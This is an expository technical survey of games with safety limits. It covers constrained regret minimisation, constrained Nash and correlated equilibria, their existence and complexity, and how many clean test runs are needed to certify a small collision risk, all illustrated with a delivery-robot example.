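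Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2018), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, prove a stronger result for games with finitely many states, where neither player sees the state or the other's moves. Either the player who wants to avoid the unsafe states has a strategy that does so on every run, or an opponent who picks every action at random causes an accident with positive probability, whatever the player does. The safe strategy chooses one definite action for each belief support. An algorithm finds it in time exponential in the number of states. It discards unsafe supports, as for a shield, except that the possible outcomes of an action include everything the opponent might do.

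An opponent can play at random without knowing anything about the robot, so secrecy does not help the robot meet a limit of zero. The minimum risk for a single agent also carries over to games with an opponent. If the algorithm discards the starting support on its $K$-th pass, a random opponent with $m$ actions causes a risk of at least $b_{\min}(\beta/m)^K$, where $\beta$ is the smallest positive probability of a step given both players' actions and $b_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the starting belief. In the icing game, a random opponent gives each fast trip a risk of 0.05.

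When the robot faced only chance, a hard limit gave it no reason to randomise. Against an opponent, randomising can raise its guaranteed average reward, even under a zero limit. Suppose two flat roads are both free of ice, and the opponent can block one of them with a van. A flat road earns 8 if it is clear and 2 if it is blocked, and the slow route still earns 4. No road can cause a collision, so every strategy meets the limit. A deterministic robot can guarantee only 4, because an opponent who knows its plan would block whichever flat road it planned to use. A secret coin toss between the flat roads guarantees 5 on average.

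The other exception arises when the robot must also reach a goal with probability one. In a situation equivalent to an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, a customer waits behind one of two doors, and the robot may knock on one door a day. A wrong guess does no harm, but the opponent can then move the customer. If the robot follows a fixed plan, an opponent who knows it can always put the customer behind the other door, and the robot never makes the delivery. If the robot tosses a coin each day, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, and the robot eventually delivers with probability one. The robot must therefore randomise to meet a limit of zero on the probability of never delivering.

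Even when a deterministic strategy can reach the goal, it may need far more memory than a randomised one. In *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) study a player who sees everything and faces an opponent who does not. To reach a goal with probability one, this player needs no memory if its strategy is randomised, but a deterministic strategy can need an amount that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If neither player sees everything, the memory a randomised strategy needs also depends on whether the player sees which actions it has drawn. Exponential memory is enough if it does, but if a separate device draws the action and doesn't report it, the requirement can again exceed every fixed tower. Chatterjee and Doyen also disprove an earlier published claim that exponential memory is enough in both cases.

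### Constrained counterfactual regret minimisation

The linear program for a game is slow to solve when the tree is large. The usual alternative is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which two strategies play each other repeatedly and improve at every information set. Davis and colleagues extend CFR to limits on one player that can be written as $f_i(x)\le0$, where $f_i$ is a convex function of the sequence probabilities $x$. For a linear limit, $f(x)=c^\top x-d$. For a limit that must hold against every opponent, $f(x)=\max_y x^\top Cy-d$, which is also convex.

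CFR calculates a counterfactual value for each action $a$ at each information set $I$. This is the expected payoff from taking $a$, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent allow the player to reach $I$, as though the player were trying to get there. The constrained version subtracts a charge for each limit. Working back from the end of the tree,

$$\tilde v(I,a)=w(I,a)+\sum_{I'}\tilde v(I')-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_{(I,a)}},\qquad \tilde v(I)=\sum_a \sigma(I,a)\,\tilde v(I,a).$$

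The term $w(I,a)$ covers outcomes that follow $a$ before the player moves again, $I'$ runs over the player's next information sets after $a$, and $\sigma(I,a)$ is the current probability of the action. Where $f_i$ has a kink, any valid slope (a subgradient) can replace the derivative. Each round then has three updates:

1. The opponent updates its strategy with ordinary CFR.
2. Each multiplier becomes $\lambda_i+\alpha f_i(x)$, cut off at 0 from below and at a chosen ceiling $\beta$ from above, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
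3. The constrained player adds $\tilde v(I,a)-\tilde v(I)$ to the running regret $\tilde R(I,a)$ of each action, then plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero.

This is the primal-dual loop again, with regrets in place of policy gradients. When the limit must hold against every opponent, the penalty is based on the opponent's most harmful reply to the current strategy. In the icing game, the penalty is 0.1 times the multiplier and applies to whichever fast route the robot uses more. At the correct multiplier of 120, the penalty is 12, twice what the robot gains from a fast trip, so the robot moves some trips to the other route. The penalty on each route averages 6, which equals the gain from a fast trip.

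The guarantees cover the average strategy over all rounds. In a game tree, the designer can deploy this average as a single strategy, since averaging sequence probabilities always gives a valid strategy. Because each $f_i$ is convex, the average strategy exceeds a limit by no more than the strategies in the individual rounds do on average.

Davis and colleagues prove three theorems, all of which assume a suitable update rule for the multipliers. The first shows that the payoff guaranteed by the average strategy approaches the best possible under the limits, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. The second bounds the excess over each limit for any ceiling $\beta$, but leaves a permanent error of up to $\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The third removes this error if $\beta$ is above every correct multiplier $\lambda_i^*$.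 It requires a condition such as Slater's, which ensures that finite correct multipliers exist. If the multipliers follow gradient steps of size $\beta/(G\sqrt T)$, the bounds become

$$\text{lost payoff}\;\le\;\frac{4(\Delta+k\beta F)M\sqrt{|A|}+2\beta G}{\sqrt T},$$

$$\text{excess over limit } i\;\le\;\frac{2(\Delta+k\beta F)M\sqrt{|A|}+\beta G}{(\beta-\lambda_i^*)\sqrt T}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of limits, $F$ bounds the slopes of the $f_i$, $G$ is the largest possible excess, and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any information set. The constant $M$ depends on the game and is at most the number of information sets, but often closer to the square root of that number.

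For the icing game, $\Delta=6$, $F=0.1$, $G=0.09$, $|A|=3$ and $M$ is at most 1. With a ceiling of 240, the theorem guarantees an excess of at most 0.001 after about 1.1 million rounds, and the bound on lost reward is then 0.24. These worst-case figures are large for a game with one decision per player.

A designer who doesn't know the correct multipliers can start with any ceiling and watch the average multiplier. If the average stays close to the ceiling, the ceiling is too low, so the designer doubles it and runs the method again.

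### Results on the transit game

Davis and colleagues tested the method on a pursuit game on a grid twice as long as it is wide. An evader tries to cross from left to right without meeting a patroller. The evader gains 1 for escaping, and loses 1 for each encounter and 0.02 for each time step before escaping. The patroller's payoff is the negative of the evader's. Each move fails with probability 0.1, and each player sees only its own position and actions.

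The patroller also has to be back at base when the game ends, and the limit applies to the probability that it isn't. Earlier work had used a large penalty instead. Whether the patroller gets back depends only on its own moves and on chance, and it never sees the evader, so the limit is linear. (The patroller's strategy uses only its position and the time, which violates perfect recall, but the theory still covers this game.)

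After 100,000 rounds on a grid of width 8, the risk was within 0.001 of the chosen limit for every limit tested. Exploitability, which measures how much the players could still gain by changing their strategies, was within 0.001 of the value from the linear program.

The method's speed advantage over the linear program grew with the size of the game. At width 6, where a strategy has about 6,000 numbers, the method was already much faster if the designer accepted slightly less precision. At width 8 and above, it was faster even when run to a precision of 0.001. At width 10, where a strategy has about 25,000 numbers, the linear program took more than ten times as long as a high-precision run of the method. These timings used a risk limit of 0.1, so an error of 0.001 was small. With the robot owner's limit of 0.01, the same error would be a tenth of the permitted risk, so the owner would need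 a stricter target or more rounds.

### Why the best reply may have to be random

Before this work, the double oracle method was a faster way to solve the transit game. It starts with a few strategies for each player and solves the game restricted to those strategies. It then adds each player's best reply to the other's solution, and repeats these steps until neither player has a better reply to add. This is fast because there is always a deterministic best reply to a fixed opponent, which a computer can find by working backwards through the tree.

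A limit on the player removes this advantage. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, the player faces the same problem as an agent under an average limit, and the best solution may be a mixture. If the opponent ices each fast route half the time, the robot's best reply within the limit is to travel fast on 20% of days, and its best deterministic reply is to take the slow route every day. Finding a constrained best reply can require solving a linear program about as large as the one for the whole game. Davis and colleagues therefore left the double oracle method out of their comparison.

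The opponent has no limit, so its most harmful reply can still be deterministic. Checking a finished strategy against every opponent is therefore much easier than finding the best strategy within the limit. The designer assigns a value of 1 to unsafe outcomes and 0 to the rest, and one backward pass through the tree gives the highest risk any opponent can cause.

### Using what the opponent has done before

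A limit that must hold against every opponent can be too cautious if the owner has records of how this opponent behaves. Suppose the records show that the opponent ices the north route on 80% to 90% of days. The south route then has a risk of at most 0.02 per trip, so the robot can take it every other day and earn 7 instead of 5.2. In the linear program, the records add inequalities on $y$. But if the opponent switches to icing the south route, the risk rises to 0.05, five times the limit.

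Davis and colleagues used limits of this kind in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. They used observed hands, including those where the opponent's card stayed hidden, to calculate confidence intervals for the probabilities of the opponent's sequences. With 99% intervals, the resulting counter-strategy earned more on average than an equilibrium strategy after fewer than 100 observed hands. Narrower intervals gave poor results when data was scarce. The intervals were often slightly inconsistent with each other, so no strategy satisfied them all, but the ceiling on the multipliers kept the method stable.

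Recent work separates learning about the opponent from guaranteeing the limit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) limits a poker player's expected loss per hand, relative to equilibrium play, against every possible opponent. The agent tracks how often the opponent takes each action and builds a cautious model once those frequencies clearly differ from equilibrium play. It then solves a game in which the opponent partly follows the model and partly plays freely. Before using the resulting strategy, the agent calculates the most any opponent could win against it and rejects it if that amount exceeds the limit.

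This check does not use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot break the limit. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy and adapts to it. In Leduc hold'em, the agent gained 6.2 times as much as it would have under a more cautious rule, which required proof that exploiting the opponent was profitable before allowing it. When Li and Huang instead mixed equilibrium play with a full best reply to the model, the result exceeded the limit by a factor of 13.6. In an audit of 36,000 hands across three games, every strategy the agent used passed the check within a small numerical tolerance.

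The same check would work for the robot. If the robot planned to travel fast on 20% of days, 12% by the north route and 8% by the south, the check would give a risk of 0.012 and reject the plan. However, the check requires a backward pass through the whole game tree, which is impractical for very large games. It also covers each hand or trip separately, so 10,000 trips that are each within the 0.01 limit can still produce 100 expected collisions.

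*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the agent may depart from a fixed reference strategy over a session. The departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Compared with the reference strategy, the agent gained 0.0718 against weak opponents in Leduc hold'em and lost 0.0126 against the worst opponent tested. Hu and colleagues screen their controllers against a set of calibration opponents, so these figures do not bound the loss against an opponent outside the tests.

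A limit on divergence gives some protection against every opponent, but not much. By Pinsker's inequality, a total divergence of $D$ can change the probability of any event in the session by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A budget of 0.02 would guarantee only that the risk rises by no more than 0.1. To keep the increase below 0.001 by this bound alone, the budget would have to be 0.000002, which leaves the policy almost no room to adapt.

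## What happens when every player has a limit?

When only the robot has a limit, its owner can require the limit to hold against every opponent, so the robot's permitted strategies are the same whatever the opponent does. When several players have limits, that requirement is often too strict. The usual requirement is only that each player stay within its limit given what the others actually do, so the strategies open to one player depend on the strategies of the rest.

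Suppose two delivery robots from different companies share a narrow bridge that never ices over. Crossing the bridge earns a robot 10 and the slow route earns it 4. If both robots cross on the same day, they collide with probability 0.1, and each owner accepts a risk of up to 0.01 per day. If the robots cross with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, both limits require $0.1\,x_1x_2\le 0.01$, or $x_1x_2\le 0.1$. Robot 1 may therefore cross every day if robot 2 crosses on at most one day in ten, but on at most one day in ten if robot 2 crosses every day.

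A constrained equilibrium is a list of strategies $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ that keeps every player within its limit and leaves no player with a better permitted strategy. With $R_i$ and $C_i$ for player $i$'s expected reward and cost, $d_i$ for its limit and $\pi_{-i}$ for the strategies of the others,

$$C_i(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad R_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\le R_i(\pi)\ \text{ for every } \pi_i' \text{ with } C_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\le d_i .$$

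A player who considers a change has to respect only its own limit. It may push another player over that player's limit. On the bridge, every pair with $x_1x_2=0.1$ is a constrained equilibrium, for example:

| Robot 1 crosses | Robot 2 crosses | Reward of robot 1 | Reward of robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of days | 10% | 10 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 20% | 7 | 5.2 |
| 31.6% | 31.6% | 5.9 | 5.9 |

These equilibria keep both robots within their limits only as long as both robots follow them. In the second row, if robot 2 started crossing every day, robot 1's risk would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. An owner who wants the limit to hold whatever the other robot does has to restrict their own robot to one crossing in ten days, which gives a reward of 4.6.

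### From markets to games with limits

Economists studied such games long before anyone used them for safety. Debreu introduced them in 1952, and two years later Arrow and Debreu used them in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954) to prove that a market can have prices at which supply meets demand. A consumer can buy only what their income covers, and that depends on prices, which the consumer does not choose. Arrow and Debreu called a game with such dependent choices an abstract economy. Their existence theorem assumes that:

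- each player chooses from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set of strategies;
- each player's payoff changes continuously with everyone's strategies, and a blend of two of the player's own strategies is never worse than the worse of the two;
- the permitted part of each player's set is convex and never empty, and it changes continuously as the others change their strategies.

In an ordinary game the third condition holds automatically, because the permitted set never changes.

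The proof relies on Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. Debreu (1975) considers it the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics and credits Nash with its first use for a problem of social equilibrium. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set. If small movements of the point never make the subset jump to somewhere new, then some point belongs to its own subset. In a game, a point is a list of everyone's strategies, and its subset contains the best permitted replies to them, so a list that belongs to its own subset is an equilibrium.

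### How a limit of zero can destroy equilibrium

The continuity condition can fail in a very small game. A robot takes the fast route with probability $x$, and its expected reward is $4+6x$. A saboteur ices that route with probability $y$, and ice now makes a collision certain, so the risk is $xy$. The saboteur loses 1/2 by icing the route and gains 1 from a collision, so its expected payoff is $(x-\tfrac12)\,y$. The robot has a limit $d$ on its risk, and the saboteur has no effective limit.

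With $d=0$, the best responses form a cycle. If the saboteur never ices the road, the robot goes fast every day. The saboteur's best response is then to ice the road every night, which means the robot must take the slow route every day. Icing now only costs the saboteur money, so the saboteur stops.

The game has no equilibrium, even when the players randomise. If $y$ is positive, however small, the robot must choose $x=0$, and the saboteur's best reply is then $y=0$. If $y=0$, the robot chooses $x=1$, and the saboteur's best reply is then $y=1$.

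For any limit above zero and up to 1/2, there is exactly one equilibrium:

$$x=\tfrac12,\qquad y=2d .$$

At $x=\tfrac12$ the saboteur earns zero whatever they do, so icing the road with probability $2d$ is as good as any other choice. The robot's risk is then exactly $d$, so it cannot go fast more often. With the owner's limit of 0.01, the saboteur ices the road on 2% of nights. The fast route then has a risk of 0.02, as in the original one-robot example, and the robot again tosses a fair coin and earns 7.

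A looser limit doesn't increase the robot's reward in this range. If the owner raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.1, the robot still goes fast half the time and earns 7, but the saboteur ices the road on 20% of nights and there are ten times as many collisions. The robot's reward starts to rise only when the limit is above 1/2, where the saboteur ices the road every night and the robot chooses $x=d$.

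A limit of zero is special because the largest permitted $x$ is then 0 for every positive $y$ but jumps to 1 at $y=0$. With a positive limit $d$, the largest permitted $x$ is the smaller of 1 and $d/y$, which changes continuously with $y$. As $d$ shrinks to 0, the equilibria approach $x=\tfrac12$, $y=0$, but that pair is not an equilibrium at $d=0$, because the robot can go fast every day if nobody ices the road.

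Slater's condition gives the same boundary. The slow route has no risk, so it leaves a slack equal to the limit $d$, which caps the robot's Lagrange multiplier at $(7-4)/d$. The equilibrium multiplier equals this cap, so it is 300 at a limit of 0.01 and grows without bound as the limit approaches zero.

The owner could restore the equilibrium at a limit of zero by requiring the robot to meet the limit against every possible saboteur. The robot may then choose any $x$ up to $d$, whatever $y$ is, and the equilibrium is $x=d$, $y=0$. The robot earns 4 at a limit of zero and 4.06 at a limit of 0.01. It earns 7 instead of 4.06 in the other equilibrium only because the saboteur holds back. If the saboteur iced the road every night while the robot kept tossing its coin, the risk would be 0.5, fifty times the limit of 0.01.

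An equilibrium can also fail to exist because a player has no permitted strategy. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, give an example that amounts to two companies that each salt one stretch of a road. Each company's robot uses only the other company's stretch, and stays within its risk limit only if the other company salts at least half of that stretch. Salt costs money, and a company's salting doesn't affect its own robot's risk, so both companies want to stop. No equilibrium therefore keeps both robots within their limits. Debreu's theorem, as Jordan and Kamgarpour summarise it, rules out this example by requiring that permitted sets are never empty. The saboteur game shows that continuity matters too, because its robot always has a permitted strategy, which is to take the slow route.

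### Games that unfold over time

Altman and Shwartz (2000) brought constrained equilibria to Markov games, in which several players' actions jointly determine how the state changes. In their model, every player sees the state and all past actions. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012) reports that Altman and Shwartz proved a stationary equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and a strong form of Slater's condition holds. In a stationary equilibrium, each player's action probabilities depend only on the current state. For long-run averages, the theorem also requires irreducibility, a condition on which states play can reach.

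The strong Slater condition requires a single margin $\eta>0$ such that every player $i$ has some strategy $v_i$ with

$$C_i(v_i,\pi_{-i})\le d_i-\eta\quad\text{for all strategies } \pi_{-i} \text{ of the others.}$$

Each player therefore needs a strategy $v_i$ that keeps its cost below its limit by a margin $\eta>0$, whatever the others do. The set of strategies a player is permitted then changes continuously with the others' strategies. Suppose a player is exactly at its limit and a small change by the others raises its cost by $\epsilon$. The player can return to its limit by following $v_i$ with probability at most $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\eta)$, which is small when $\epsilon$ is small, and its old strategy otherwise. Without a margin, $\eta=0$ and the formula gives 1, so the player may have to abandon its old strategy after the slightest change. This happens to the robot in the saboteur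 game with a limit of zero.

In *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023) extended the existence result to very general state spaces and undiscounted total payoffs. They assume that, whatever the players do, the expected length of a run is bounded and very long runs are uniformly rare. They also need Slater's condition, bounded payoffs and some continuity of payoffs and transitions. The equilibrium strategies again need no memory, and no player could gain by switching to a permitted strategy that uses memory.

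### When players cannot see one another's states

Two companies' robots would not normally see each other's position or battery. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues study this case in *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, with power control in wireless networks as their application. Each player has its own state, which depends only on that player's actions and on chance. A player sees only its own states and actions. The players affect one another only through their costs, which depend on everyone's states and actions and are averaged over the long run.

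Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Under any stationary strategy, each player's state ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.
2. The strong Slater condition holds.
3. No player bases its actions on the costs it has actually incurred.

Under these assumptions, there is a constrained equilibrium in which each player's action probabilities depend only on its own current state. In the single-agent results, by contrast, an agent with hidden state may need its whole history. Players don't need theirs here because it contains no information about the others. Robot 1 can't learn anything about where robot 2 is today from its own past positions, so it has no belief to update. The third assumption is necessary because if robot 1 could react to collisions, it could use them to estimate how often robot 2 crosses the bridge.

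The proof reduces each player's problem to an ordinary CMDP. If the others use stationary strategies, each of them spends a fixed fraction of its time in each state and action, and player $i$ can average its costs over those fractions. If robot 2 spends 20% of its days on the bridge, every crossing by robot 1 has a risk of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Robot 1 can then find its best reply with the usual linear program over occupancy measures. The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, and the strong Slater condition gives them the continuity that Kakutani's theorem requires. Altman and colleagues note that this continuity can fail without the condition, even with only one player.

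These existence proofs do not provide an algorithm for finding an equilibrium. Singh and Hemachandra turn the search into a single optimisation problem by combining every player's linear program with its dual. The global minima of this problem correspond exactly to the stationary equilibria. Their method covers the independent-state games and two-player games in which one player controls the state. For two players with independent states whose limits do not depend on each other, the problem is quadratic but not convex. Some algorithms find a global minimum, but a general-purpose solver may stop at a local one, which may not be an equilibrium.

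### One limit that everyone shares

On the bridge, both limits concern the same event, so a robot that breaks its own limit also breaks the other's. Rosen proved in 1965 that games with a shared limit have an equilibrium if each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy and the set of permitted combinations of strategies is convex. The bridge game doesn't meet the second condition because the average of two permitted pairs of strategies can break the limit, as with the hill road and its shortcut.

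Jordan and Kamgarpour replace joint convexity with the weaker condition that each player's permitted set is convex when the others' strategies are fixed. More exactly, they write each limit as $c_j(x)\ge\alpha_j$, where $c_j$ is concave in each player's own strategy. They also assume that at least one permitted list exists and that, wherever some limits are exactly met, every player can move in a direction that creates slack in all of those limits. The bridge example meets these conditions because either robot can always lower the risk by crossing less often. Unlike Debreu's theorem, theirs allows games where one player's choice would leave another with no permitted reply.

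The permitted region may be curved or consist of several separate pieces, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that each piece can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself, by moving one player after another to the centre of that player's permitted set. They then use a more general fixed-point theorem that covers such shapes, applying it to a map in which the players choose their best replies one at a time, because simultaneous changes could take them outside the region.

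They also give a learning method for potential games, in which a single function records how much any player gains from a change of strategy. Each player follows the slope of

$$u_i(x)+\eta\sum_j\log\big(c_j(x)-\alpha_j\big),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $\eta$ is a small weight. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack disappears, so with suitable step sizes the players never break a limit, even during learning. After a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$, at least one round's strategies form an equilibrium to within $\epsilon$. Without limits the corresponding figure is $1/\epsilon^2$. The players need exact slopes and a starting point that is strictly within every limit, and finding a permitted starting point can itself be NP-hard. In a simulated network with five players and two capacity limits, the method converged and never exceeded either capacity.

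Safety during learning does not guarantee a fair division of the risk. The two robots on the bridge play a potential game, because each robot's reward depends only on its own route. If they start with equal crossing rates, the method keeps them equal. But if robot 1 starts slightly ahead, the penalty holds down robot 2's crossing rate more than robot 1's, because robot 2 is more likely to meet the other robot when it crosses. The gap then widens towards the equilibrium in which robot 1 crosses every day and robot 2 crosses on one day in ten.

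### What a shared signal adds

The robots could do better with a traffic light, which can produce a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a device draws a recommendation for each player and shows it only to that player, and every player has reason to comply. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) adds limits to this idea. The joint recommendations must respect the limits, and no player can do better by responding differently to its recommendations while still respecting them.

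Suppose the light sends only robot 1 across on 45% of days, only robot 2 on another 45%, and both on the remaining 10%. The risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each robot crosses on 55% of days and earns 7.3, compared with 5.9 in the equal equilibrium without a light. A robot would earn more if it also crossed on its red days, but the other robot is always on the bridge then, so to stay within its limit it would have to give up more crossings on green days than it gained.

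Without limits, both robots would cross every day whatever the light showed, and this would be the only correlated equilibrium. Boufous and colleagues also show that a constrained correlated equilibrium need not be an ordinary correlated equilibrium. An outcome that players would normally abandon can be stable if every profitable change breaks a limit.

They also state an existence theorem for games where a single non-empty, closed and convex set of joint distributions restricts all players together. Convexity matters because, if the players may use only outcomes without randomness, a game with no deterministic equilibrium has no constrained correlated equilibrium. The proof in the 2023 paper has a gap because it treats a map as continuous, although the map can jump when a profitable change stops being permitted.

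With separate limits for each player, a signal does not always restore an equilibrium. In the saboteur game with a limit of zero, the robot must never go fast when the saboteur's signal is to ice the road. Icing the road is then always a loss for the saboteur, who ignores the signal and never does it. But the robot can then go fast every day, which gives the saboteur a reason to ice the road again.

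### Why a signal no longer makes the problem easy

In ordinary games, correlated equilibria are usually much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, in which the players randomise independently. Linear programming quickly finds a correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Fixed-point arguments such as Kakutani's guarantee that problems in the class PPAD have solutions, but those solutions may be hard to find. Researchers do not expect a fast algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, which are the hardest in the class.

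Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that limits remove this advantage, because finding any constrained correlated equilibrium, even an approximate one, is PPAD-complete. They assume that every player always has a response that meets its limits, and they allow a small positive excess $\nu$ over each limit, which rules out cases like the saboteur game at zero.

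The proof reduces finding a Nash equilibrium to finding a constrained correlated equilibrium. In the simplest case, two players, left and right, choose from the same list of actions. Right receives the payoff in a matrix $B$ and left receives its negative. A signal may correlate their actions in any way, but left's limits force its overall action frequencies to equal right's. Let $h$ be these common frequencies and $B(z)$ right's expected payoff under the joint distribution $z$.

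Left can ignore the signal, but its limits then allow it only to play $h$. Right can ignore the signal and play any $y$. If neither gains by this,

$$-B(z)\ge -h^\top B h,\qquad B(z)\ge h^\top B\,y\quad\text{for every } y .$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $B(z)$, the only term that depends on the correlation, and leaves

$$h^\top B h\;\ge\; h^\top B\,y\quad\text{for every } y .$$

The frequencies $h$ are therefore a best reply to themselves. For any two-player game, we can build $B$ from the payoffs so that $h$ contains a Nash equilibrium of that game. A fast method for finding constrained correlated equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria fast. Without left's limits, the game between left and right is zero-sum and a linear program solves it, so the difficulty comes from the limits alone.

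The full proof makes a left and a right copy of every player in a larger game and accounts for the small excess $\nu$. Finding a constrained correlated equilibrium is hard for two players with many actions, and also for many players who each have few actions and limits. It is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, because a constrained equilibrium with independent strategies is also a constrained correlated one. For a fixed number of players and a fixed error, an algorithm takes about $k^{\log k}$ steps for $k$ actions. Bernasconi and colleagues show that this is essentially the best possible under a standard conjecture.

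In ordinary games, if each player uses a learning rule that keeps their own regret low, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Bernasconi and colleagues ask whether automated bidders in online advertising, whose budgets depend on one another's bids, could reach a constrained correlated equilibrium in the same way. No learning rule can guarantee reaching one quickly in every such game unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

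### Ordinary equilibria with payoffs in a given range

The constrained existence problem has a confusingly similar name, but it is about whether a game has an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff lies in a given range. Players may still choose any strategy, because the range only restricts which equilibria count.

The saboteur game shows the difference. If we add a bystander who has no moves and loses 1 whenever there is a collision, no equilibrium gives the bystander a payoff of at least −0.01. A robot without a limit goes fast every day and the saboteur ices the road every night, so there is a collision every time. With a limit of 0.01 on the robot, however, the game has a constrained equilibrium with a risk of exactly 0.01.

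*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies this problem for games in which the players move at the same time and every run eventually ends. No algorithm can solve it exactly in general, even with ten players. The paper gives the first algorithm that solves an approximate version without restricting the players' strategies. The algorithm distinguishes games that have an equilibrium in the range from games that have no approximate equilibrium even near the range.

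The algorithm works because late moves have little effect on the payoffs. If the game has $N$ positions before the end and every possible transition has probability at least $p$, the probability that a run is still going after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-p^N)^k$. After enough steps, the players can switch to memoryless strategies and change the payoffs only slightly. With ten positions, $p=\tfrac12$, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.01, the bound on the number of steps before the switch is about 68,000. After this switch, the algorithm needs only two numbers per player, the expected payoff and the most the player could get by deviating, and it approximates which combinations are possible. The algorithm takes exponential time, and the problem is PSPACE-hard even when the players take turns.

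Changing how players judge risk makes the exact problem easier. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, considers pessimists, who judge a strategy by the worst payoff that has positive probability, and optimists, who judge it by the best. The constrained existence problem is then NP-complete for turn-based games, and solvable in polynomial time if everyone is an optimist. Henzinger and Thejaswini prove NP-completeness for simultaneous moves too. But for a pessimist, as under a hard limit, it matters only whether a collision is possible, not how likely it is, so these equilibria cannot express a collision probability limit of 0.01.

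## How can anyone check that a policy meets a small limit?

The simplest check is to run the finished policy many times and count violations. Suppose the runs are independent and each has a violation with probability $p$. All $N$ runs are then clean with probability $(1-p)^N$. After a clean record, the owner can rule out every $p$ that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

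$$(1-p_{\max})^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to AI agents that need human approval until their record is long enough. Checking the delivery robot's limit of 0.01 takes 299 clean runs. Checking a limit of one in a million takes about three million, or 8,200 years of testing for one robot making one trip a day.

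The bound is the largest risk that the record cannot rule out, not a forecast. After ten clean runs the bound is 26%, but someone who started by treating all risks as equally likely would put the chance of a violation on the next run at 1/12, or about 8%. The bound applies to a single run, so the risk over many runs can be much higher.

A clean-record test also rejects many acceptable policies. The robot with the fair coin has a risk of exactly 0.01 and passes the 299-run test only 5% of the time, while a robot with half that risk passes 22% of the time. A test can allow a few violations, but it then needs more runs. If the limit is 0.01 and a system's true risk is half that, the confidence interval in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) implies that the system needs about 770 runs for a 50% chance of passing. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs.

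Testing more policies makes it more likely that one over the limit will pass. If an owner tests 20 policies at 95% confidence and their risks are all just above 0.01, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calibration. The owner could test each of the 20 policies at 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound from $3/N$ to $6/N$.

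### Violations that nobody notices

The robot may scrape a parked car without anyone seeing it. If the tester notices each violation with probability $q$, a run produces a noticed violation with probability $qp$. The same derivation then gives

$$(1-qp_{\max})^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{qN}.$$

| Limit | Clean runs needed, $q=1$ | $q=2/3$ | $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 448 | 2,995 |
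| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,493 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 4.5 million | 30 million |

The owner cannot estimate $q$ from the test runs alone, because a risk of 0.01 with $q=0.1$ gives the same rate of recorded collisions as a risk of 0.001 with $q=1$. Estimating $q$ takes separate evidence, for example from staged collisions. If the detector catches 30 out of 30 staged collisions, then $q$ is at least 0.88 with 97.5% confidence. Using 97.5% confidence for the clean runs too gives an upper bound on the risk of $4.2/N$, with 95% confidence overall. This assumes that real collisions are as easy to detect as staged ones.

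Hidden conditions also have to occur in the tests as often as in real use. If all 299 clean runs were in summer, they provide no bound on the risk in winter. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* corrects for such differences by dividing the test cases into classes and weighting each class by its modelled frequency. If half the test runs were on ice, the robot's owner would give the icy results a weight of 0.2 and the dry ones 0.8. To apply this correction, the tester must know which runs were icy and how common ice is.

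### One run tests one draw

If a randomised policy makes fresh draws in every test run and every real run, the $3/N$ bound holds for its average risk. But a policy with a low average risk can still contain a dangerous component. Suppose a mixture policy contains 1,000 policies from training, and one of them always collides. The overall risk is 0.001, well below the limit of 0.01, and a 299-run test has a 74% chance of never drawing the bad component. If the owner has 1,000 robots and each draws its policy once and keeps it, then on average one robot will collide on every trip it makes. Testing with a fixed random seed is worse, because every run then uses the same component.

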